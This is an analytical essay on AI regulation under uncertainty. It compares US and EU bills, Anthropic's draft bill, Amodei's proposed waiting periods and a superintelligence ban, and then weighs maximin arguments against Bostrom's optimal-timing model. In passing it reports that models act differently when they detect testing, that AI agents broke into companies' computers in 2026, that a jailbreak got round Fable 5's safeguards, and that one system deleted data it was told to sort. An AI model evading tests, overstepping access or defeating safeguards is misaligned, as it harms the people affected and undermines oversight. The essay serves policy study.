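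Developers also hold most of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that developers know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how their models did on internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves. Outsiders can't repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the companies have stronger models in-house than any they sell. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, although a developer that runs its own tests also decides what to look for.

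Nobody has seen AI systems permanently escape human control, the harm people fear most, so regulators have no record from which to estimate how often it happens. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. Regulators therefore have to rely on tests instead of proof, as they do with chemicals. Unlike a chemical, however, a model may behave differently because it is being tested, and models have become better at telling a test from real use.

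In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report recommends no policy. The dilemma differs slightly from the choice between false alarms and missed dangers, because an early rule can produce both by burdening harmless models and missing dangerous ones. For example, several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Developers have since found that they can also improve a finished model by giving it more computing time for each answer, which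 doesn't count toward the threshold.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into outside companies' computers in 2026. A small-scale loss of control was therefore no longer hypothetical, although no incident caused catastrophic harm.

### Promises and disclosure

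The table ranks seven measures from least to most precautionary, based mainly on how little evidence of danger each requires and how much it then allows a government to do.

| Measure | Trigger | Evidence required | Response | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | None in law | None in law | Companies police themselves | On nobody |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None that the model is dangerous | The company publishes its safety plans and reports incidents | On nobody, though the company must disclose |
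| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Enough to convince a federal judge | A court suspends the model | On the government |
| Frontier Act | Present or impending risk of harm on the same scale | A written finding, or a preliminary one for the first 45 days | The Secretary of Commerce suspends or restricts the model | On the government |
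| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | "Serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can demand mitigation | The company assesses and reduces risks; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | On the company for its duties, on the Commission for restrictions |
| Amodei's principles | Training or using a frontier model, or crossing a capability threshold | Test results; none for the waiting period | A regulator can block training, use or release; new models wait 60 to 90 days | Mostly on the company |
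| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence | Capability alone | A permanent ban, and a temporary pause on advanced AI | No proof of safety lifts the ban |

President Trump's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (September 2026) is a voluntary agreement with AI companies. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), it is "morally binding" and relies largely on the companies to police themselves. A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

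California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it does not let the state block a model.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take. He reasons from option value that detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, while disclosure would supply the evidence for better laws later.

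A disclosure law works only if the disclosures are informative. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued in July 2026 that SpaceXAI may have broken the law by releasing its Grok 4.5 model without the required report. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. He thinks a company could game such reports fairly easily if it wanted to.

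### Power to suspend a model

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes its main provisions. Independent evaluators, whom AI companies could pay, would assess frontier models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws.

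Some cut-off is defensible because people can still sue over smaller harms, though TechSpot mocked the idea that 49 deaths would not be enough. The requirement that the danger be imminent is more of a problem. Suppose that suspending a model for three months would cost its maker and users $2 billion, and that an attack using it would do $50 billion of damage. Suspension would then reduce expected losses if the chance of the attack exceeded about 4 per cent. A judge who has to find an imminent danger would probably require a much higher probability.

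The draft is also narrower than Amodei's June proposal. He wanted the government to be able to block models that posed "unacceptable risks" in four areas. The reported draft omits one of them, automated research that speeds up the other dangers. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represented its published proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the Frontier Act. The Next Web later reported that Anthropic would rewrite the wording on state laws.

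Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use without going to court first. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

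Fixed dates address a weakness in the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, which allow a precaution to continue because nobody is learning anything new. But they also make a precaution harder to keep in place while research continues. If researchers need a year to establish that a danger is real, the Secretary has to make a new case every 90 days, using evidence that mostly belongs to the developer. The bill partly addresses this by giving licensed outside assessors access to the largest developers' unredacted records at any time.

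How precautionary these orders would be depends on the definition of an imminent catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one. Under a literal reading, a model that creates a material risk today would qualify even if the harm were years away, though a court might well read the definition more narrowly. The bill sets no probability threshold for "material", so the Secretary's evidence could range from near-proof to a reasoned suspicion.

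For routine assessments, the bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A model with benefits worth $20 billion and a 10 per cent chance of causing $5 billion in damage would pass, because the expected loss is only $0.5 billion. The same 10 per cent chance might still justify an emergency order, because the test for those orders excludes benefits.

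The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents well before the government could act on them. *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act* points out that three of the four kinds of incident the bill lists, including the loss of control of a model, involve no actual harm. But officials could only raise the bill's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

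LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. Trahan is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and adding audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. Trahan's party won both chambers of Congress in November, but any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

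American officials have already restricted models without a new law. On 12 June 2026 the government barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos. The reported reason was a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that let Fable 5 look for weaknesses in software. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended both models for everyone. It called the jailbreak narrow but worked with officials on a fix, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to persuade a judge that more than 50 people were in danger before they could suspend a model. The government did not have to show this in June, when it acted on a weakness that someone had found.

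### The European Union's two sets of duties

The EU AI Act ranks above the Frontier Act in precaution because it doesn't require harm to be imminent or to reach a minimum number of deaths. Since August 2025 it has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to health and safety. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and a maker that disagrees has to argue otherwise. The European Commission can demand mitigation where an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", and can restrict or withdraw a model. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the work of Bengio and colleagues, notes that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

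The other set of duties covers high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The provider must show that a system meets the law's requirements before selling it, usually through its own assessment. This is the part of the Act most like the EU's rules on medicines and pesticides. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some until December 2027 and others until August 2028, largely because the technical standards for proving compliance were not ready.

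### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposes five principles for legislation. He rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but he thinks developers should slow down. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the principles in some detail.

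- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
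- Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The last of these is close to the strong form of the principle, since a company would have to meet a safety standard before it could continue. How strict it is depends on the thresholds, and Amodei gives no values for them. The waiting period is unusual because every large advance would trigger it, even without evidence against the particular model.

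If each generation of models has to wait 90 days before working on the next, a company can develop at most about four generations a year, however fast the models work. With a 60-day wait, the limit is about six. The rule would therefore slow development little while human researchers still determine its speed, and would matter most if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly. A company might avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, none large enough to trigger it.

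As with the pesticide, the value of waiting depends on what the tests would reveal, and nobody knows how many dangerous models 60 to 90 days of tests would catch. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety group, thinks the proposed periods are too short. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so approving models one at a time could become "a stamp of approval" for companies that continue to act dangerously. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports both objections. The second is more serious, because a longer wait does not help if the tests are unreliable.

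Anthropic also took its own precaution by postponing its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says the company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). He says no security incident prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. By his account, this was a fairly pure case of precaution, since the company accepted a definite delay to guard against a harm that had not happened.

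Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before any model that advances the frontier can help with research on later ones, which is between a sixth and a quarter of the period it wants Congress to impose. Diario TI reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic decides how long they last and whether they have worked, and outsiders cannot check whether it would otherwise have been ready to start training in November. Its rivals are free to carry on. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

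Bullock doubts that Anthropic will lobby for what its chief executive recommends in the essay. He points out that the only federal bill the company has backed is the October draft, which did little of what the essay proposes. The essay says states should be free to adopt stricter safety rules, but the draft would have overridden some state safety rules. Anthropic can resolve this doubt fairly easily by supporting a bill that contains the five principles.

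### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. Developers who broke the rules could go to prison for 20 years. In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* listed it among bills not yet formally introduced, but Common Dreams later described it as introduced. Congress has not passed it. Britain has a proposal on the same subject, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

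The proposed American ban goes beyond the strong form of the precautionary principle, because a company with perfect evidence of safety would still be breaking the law. The pause would end when Congress had written regulations, regardless of what researchers had learned by then. The best argument for such a rule is the risk of ruin. If a superintelligent system might permanently end human control, and no test could show beforehand that it would not, a promise to lift the ban once a company proved its system safe would mean little and would encourage companies to produce bad proofs.

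The bill's definition of superintelligence is unclear, however. According to a summary of the bill, it includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". If that means every cognitive task, a company could comply by keeping its system bad at one of them. If it means most tasks, the ban might cover systems that companies are about to build or have already built. The summary's other test, whether a system could dominate humans or overthrow the government, addresses the feared harm more directly but is much harder to measure before that harm occurs.

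### The case against these laws

In September 2026, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

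Sceptics answer that the warnings are good for business. Anthropic called for a pause earlier in 2026, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and Scientific American reported that some people read such statements as a business strategy. That motive is a reason to discount what Anthropic says about its own models, but not to discount evidence from people with nothing to sell. Companies that play down the danger also have a commercial interest. Trump's own officials took at least one kind of danger seriously when they restricted Fable 5.

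The Trump administration also objects to burdensome regulation. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy at an early stage, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". When Fiefia proposed a Utah law much like SB 53, the White House called it "unfixable" and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

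The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all kinds of state AI laws, and legislatures enacted 131 of these in 2025. Requiring a handful of developers to publish safety reports probably has very little effect on whether a hospital adopts an AI system. The group's complaint about conflicting state rules is more persuasive, particularly for small firms, but the heaviest duties in the Frontier Act apply only to developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over the past three years.

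That exemption has not satisfied Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He says that rules for laboratories with large legal teams let the incumbents write the law and "close the club" behind them. He has a point about standards and audits, because the big companies will help design them and a newcomer that reaches the frontier will have to pay for compliance out of a smaller income. A 90-day waiting period, however, could erase most of a leading company's advantage over a rival just behind it, since Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's view that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a model. Orders under the Frontier Act do expire, though, and companies can challenge them in court.

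Other critics want laws to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself, as IBM's Christina Montgomery urged Congress to do in testimony to a US Senate committee in May 2023. IBM had an interest in this because it sells AI, but the argument has merit. The same model can draft a letter or screen job applicants, and only the second use needs rules about discrimination. Medical and lending regulators also know their own fields. But because this approach regulates deployers, it doesn't cover dangers that arise before deployment, such as a model escaping during testing or a foreign government stealing its weights.

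### Precaution, prevention and response

Under the German distinction between averting a danger and *Vorsorge* (precaution), Anthropic's draft bill counts as averting a danger, because the danger would already be known by the time a judge could find a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties. The Frontier Act's emergency orders also count as averting a danger if courts read "imminent" in its everyday sense, but they are precautionary if courts follow the Act's own definition.

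Amodei's waiting period and capability thresholds and the Sanders–Casar ban are precautionary in the strict sense, because they would restrict a model before anyone had shown that it was dangerous. The EU's duties on systemic risk also apply before proof of harm, but they mostly leave models on the market and require companies to assess and reduce the risks. SB 53 is precautionary in the weak sense, because California acted without waiting for certainty but required only information.

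Other measures respond to harm that has already happened. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited one of the 2026 break-ins when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write guidelines on tracking and controlling agents. The EU's rules on recruitment and credit deal largely with familiar kinds of unfairness, the everyday harm that some critics say the frontier bills ignore.

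The break-ins also moved parts of the older proposals from precaution to prevention, much as research did for asbestos. Requirements to keep agents inside their test environments, or to report the loss of control of a model, now address events that are known to happen. The case for a ban on superintelligence still depends on inferring a total failure from small ones, and the incidents do not show how likely that is.

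## AI catastrophe weighed against the cost of delay

A government that does not know how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe might still decide to guard against the worst case. But if advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it means some people will die waiting for the cures. Legal scholars disagree about whether governments should base the decision on the worst case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated how much risk people alive today should accept to get the cures sooner.

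### The maximin case for regulating AI

The law professor Matthew Tokson argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that when a technology creates more than a trivial risk of catastrophe, officials should choose the policy with the best worst outcome, a rule known as maximin. For AI, he takes that to mean regulating now. He was answering *AI Snake Oil*, which argues that estimates of extinction risk are too uncertain for governments to base policy on. Tokson cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more. He thinks that if a regulator's own scientists said this about any other technology, few people would tell it to wait for an exact figure.

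Tokson also denies that the experts' estimates are baseless. A forecaster can split the danger into steps, look for precedents for each, and multiply the steps' probabilities to get an overall estimate. For example, programs already beat people at chess, one system told to sort data quickly learned to delete it, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. The method is reasonable, but multiplying magnifies disagreements about the steps. Someone who gives each of three steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a total of 51 per cent, while someone who gives each step 20 per cent gets 0.8 per cent.

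This part of the argument fits badly with maximin, a rule for people who have no usable probabilities. An official who trusts the figure of 10 per cent can weigh it against the benefits of AI. Tokson concedes that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it blocked outweighed the harms, but maximin leaves out that comparison. He also supported a fairly mild bill, California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models. Officials can defend such requirements without maximin, and the bill would not have ruled out the worst case. Taken literally, maximin favours a ban, unless a ban's own worst case is equally bad.

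### Sunstein on what maximin gives up

Sunstein accepts more of the case for maximin than one might expect from his earlier criticism of precaution. He thinks Knightian uncertainty is real, though rare in regulation, and doubts that anyone can give a well-founded probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years. He also rejects the common objection that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, because it assumes officials know the probabilities and are ignoring them.

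Sunstein argues that the choice depends on how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and on how much officials lose by avoiding it. For example, a ban would make little sense if it gave up a possible gain of $2 billion a year to avoid a possible loss of $10 million.

AI is a hard case because the possible gains and losses are both enormous. The size of the gains means that AI does not meet Gardiner's condition that people care little about what they give up. Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. The combined expense of many precautions can also be disastrous. A society that paid heavily to eliminate each of 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability might impoverish itself and have nothing left for a serious danger with a 90 per cent chance of happening.

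Sunstein nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he gives AI as an example. He and Tokson could therefore support the same law, but Sunstein disagrees that officials can choose it by looking only at the worst case.

### Estimating the costs and benefits anyway

In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022) recommends numerical cost-benefit analysis even for threats of extinction. He argues that officials cannot avoid probabilities, because every policy, including doing nothing, is a bet that its benefits exceed its costs, and that they should therefore state their estimates and improve them. Sunstein answers this kind of argument by noting that an observer could infer probabilities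 from the choices of his two Labradors, which does not show that the dogs know the odds. He is right that a choice does not supply evidence, but other people can challenge a written estimate more easily than an unstated one.

Phillips-Robins's practical objections to maximin are more convincing. Like Sunstein in his earlier work, he points out that either developing AI or delaying it may lead to catastrophe, since AI might destroy humanity, but it might also design cures for the worst diseases. He also argues that because no realistic policy eliminates every chance of disaster, maximin does not help officials choose between safety tests, licences and more research.

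But almost any precaution passes a cost-benefit test when the possible harm is extinction, because the break-even probability is so low when all eight billion people could die. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to distrust any calculation that depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, unless they can also explain in words why the policy should work. This is good advice about very unlikely threats, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. It gives less reason to dismiss the threat from AI, because the experts Tokson cites put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

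### Bostrom's 97 per cent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a high risk of extinction could be worth taking to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. This surprised many readers because he had spent more than two decades warning about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people already alive.

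In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, so they live an average of about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching now gives (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

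Bostrom then allows for people who care less about the distant future. With a yearly risk of death *m* and a discount rate *ρ*, a person's remaining life is worth 1/(*m* + *ρ*) discounted years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the 40 years are worth 18.2 discounted years and the 1,400 years only 32.6. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44 per cent. The table applies his formulas to several sets of assumptions. "Diminishing returns" means that each extra year is worth less than the one before.

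| Average years left after a successful launch | Other assumptions | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | None | 97% |
| 60 | None | 33% |
| 1,400 | 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 1 billion | 3% discount rate | 45% |
| 60 | 3% discount rate | 15% |
| 1,400 | 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 72% |
| 1,400 | 3% discount rate, life twice as good, diminishing returns | 61% |

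Some readers objected that the result depends mostly on the assumed lifespan. They are right about the 97 per cent figure, which falls to 33 per cent if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life. Bostrom answered that he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy could rise despite a high risk, and that in his fuller models even a billion-year lifespan would not always favour an immediate launch. The table supports this, since a billion-year lifespan raises the limit by only one percentage point when discounting is applied. But the result then depends heavily on the discount rate and on how much better life would become, and nobody has much evidence about either.

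### The best date to launch

The simple model offers only a launch now or never. Bostrom's next model allows a delay, during which researchers make AI safer and people go on dying. Let *p* be the risk of extinction from launching today, *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the risk afterwards (1/1,400). The wait that gives the most expected years of life is

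*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. A year's work lowers it by two percentage points, to 18 per cent. In the same year 2.5 per cent of people die, each of whom would have had an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, so the delay also lowers the average person's chance of a very long life by about two points. The gain and the loss nearly balance, and the best wait is only eight months.

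Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the best delay. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best choice is to launch immediately if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, because waiting reduces it so little. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it falls by 99 per cent a year, a delay of 12 months is enough.

The next table gives Bostrom's results when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. Each row adds an assumption to the row above.

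| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good afterwards | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the recommended delay because the centuries to be gained count for less, while a better life after launch shortens it. Under the assumptions in the last row, the recommended launch would come when the remaining risk of killing everyone was between 18 and 21 per cent, whether the initial risk was 20, 50 or 80 per cent.

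These models overstate how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or just under 0.8 per cent of the world's population, but the models assume that 2.5 per cent die each year. Most deaths come in old age, so an average of 40 years left does not mean that a fortieth of the population dies every year. Using the actual death rate in the formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years. The correct wait is probably a little shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Correcting the death rate changes the 20 per cent case more than any of the refinements in the table do.

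### Priority for the worst-off

Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor launching superintelligence earlier. People who are old or seriously ill may not survive a delay, and people with miserable lives have less to lose if the launch goes wrong. The view that about 70 years make a full life would favor a later launch, since the young would have much more to lose than the old. Bostrom rejects that view. He thinks people value extra years less in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

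His argument assumes that the new medicine reaches the people who need it most, but one reader pointed out that the rich might keep it for themselves. The average hardly reflects this problem. If half of the survivors got 1,400 years and the other half still had 40, the average would be 720 years and the highest acceptable risk in the simple model would be 94 per cent. But half of humanity would have taken an enormous risk for no benefit. If that half included most of the poor and the sick, giving priority to the worst-off would be a reason to delay until wider access was likely.

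### Hurry, then pause

Bostrom's preferred strategy depends on safety work becoming much more productive once researchers have the finished system. Until then, they have to study weaker models and guess how the finished one will behave. In one scenario, he assumes the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25 per cent for the next year, and 5 per cent after that.

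If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the first four months or so of a pause lower it to about 14 per cent, and the next year lowers it to 10.5. Another year would lower it by only half a percentage point, so the best pause is about 16 months. If the system would otherwise take ten years to build, and the risk would fall by 5 per cent a year in the meantime, then under the model it is better to build it at once and take the same 16-month pause. The launch comes nine years sooner than it would after ten years of development and the best pause in that case, which is under four months, but the risk at launch is about 10.5 per cent instead of 8.

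Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would fall within the first and most productive phase. But Bostrom assumes the burst of safety progress and has not measured it. Without it, a late pause would be no more useful than an early one, and researchers would have lost years of preparation by hurrying. A very capable system might also be dangerous while researchers were studying it.

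He also models a pause that ends when test results are good enough. In his model, a system with a 20 per cent risk of causing extinction passes each test 80 per cent of the time, so the tests cannot reliably distinguish it from one with a 10 per cent risk. The value of testing is therefore small, at most 3.6 per cent of expected utility across his eight scenarios. Better tests would be worth more if developers acted on the results.

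Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less careful countries, or military projects might continue under an exemption. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. He prefers that a leading developer use up its own lead on safety work, because that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up. But he concedes that any such lead is only a few months, much less than the 16 months in the example. He says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

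### Future people and the 97 per cent who would die

Most of the criticism concerns what the model leaves out. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote in reply to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting only their own years of life leaves out both wishes. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He noted that concern for children favours delay while concern for elderly parents favours speed, and said the wish to avoid extinction belonged in a separate analysis. He also said he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view.

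Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, argued that a view indifferent to extinction should have no place in public decisions. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. That is true, but it does not show that governments give future people no weight. Habryka gave the example of a world where everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until death. Almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, although nobody now alive would die any sooner.

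Even a modest concern for later generations makes the best launch date considerably later. Another reader took the case with a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, and assumed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. The best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. People's remaining life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,000, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19 per cent to 6 per cent. The years lost by waiting are fairly few compared with the reduction in risk, so the original answer depends on giving future people almost no weight.

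The same reader found a more disturbing implication in one of Bostrom's footnotes, which says the probability of extinction can also be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Under the simple model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 per cent of people for certain if the other 3 per cent got 1,400 years of life each. Most people would find this monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to prefer it to a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have descendants.

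Bostrom replied that he had never meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable, only to show that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that level. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting technology progress, and would leave a very unequal result. Both distinctions are reasonable, but they depend on values outside the model. A developer that launches a system it believes has a high chance of killing everyone is also doing more than letting technology progress. The objection succeeds against anyone who treats total expected years as a sufficient reason to launch, but it does not refute Bostrom's claim about life expectancy.

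### Häggström on consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes some of the same criticisms in *Full speed ahead!*, but focuses on consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but launching the AI would put everyone at risk, including those who had refused. He thinks unanimous consent is too much to ask, but that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people, offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would dismiss the question with an obscenity. He cites no survey, and some people with fatal diseases would surely accept.

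Bostrom had told another critic that an analyst can work out the trade-offs to inform a choice, whoever has the right to make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question, because using a model to find the best date for the average person gives no company the right to impose that date on everyone.

Häggström also calls the paper's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation while still publishing the argument for it. The charge is partly unfair, since the restriction is in the subtitle and Bostrom explains it before presenting any model. But the abstract and conclusion present the comparison with surgery as simply the right way to think about superintelligence, and it would be a poor comparison for anyone who cares about future generations. Kulveit predicted that people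 would quote the paper as a general case for speed, and Bostrom called this plausible.

The model also omits ways of saving lives without superintelligence. Bostrom recognises that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait and works through examples, but does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Another reader objected that AI might do worse than kill people, for instance by helping a few powerful people enslave the rest. A model that counts death as the worst result leaves out such outcomes, which would lower the acceptable risk.

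### Bostrom in 2003, and the assumptions that decide

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space quickly. He estimated that each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives, because so many people could eventually live among the stars. Extinction, however, would lose all of those potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose less than one per cent of them. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

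Bostrom had not changed his mind about the logic, since the 2003 paper already said that someone who counts only existing people, and thinks they might live to enjoy the benefits, should put more emphasis on speed. The two papers differ because they count different people's lives. In the 2026 model, with a risk of 20 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about two percentage points. The threshold falls to about half a point with the actual death rate, and to a ten-millionth of a point on the 2003 view.

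Few governments hold either view purely. A government that gave later generations even the modest weight in the 10 per cent example would accept a delay of years in many cases where the best delay in the 2026 model is only months. The assumed lifespan and the discount rate would matter much less to it, because they affect only what existing people gain.

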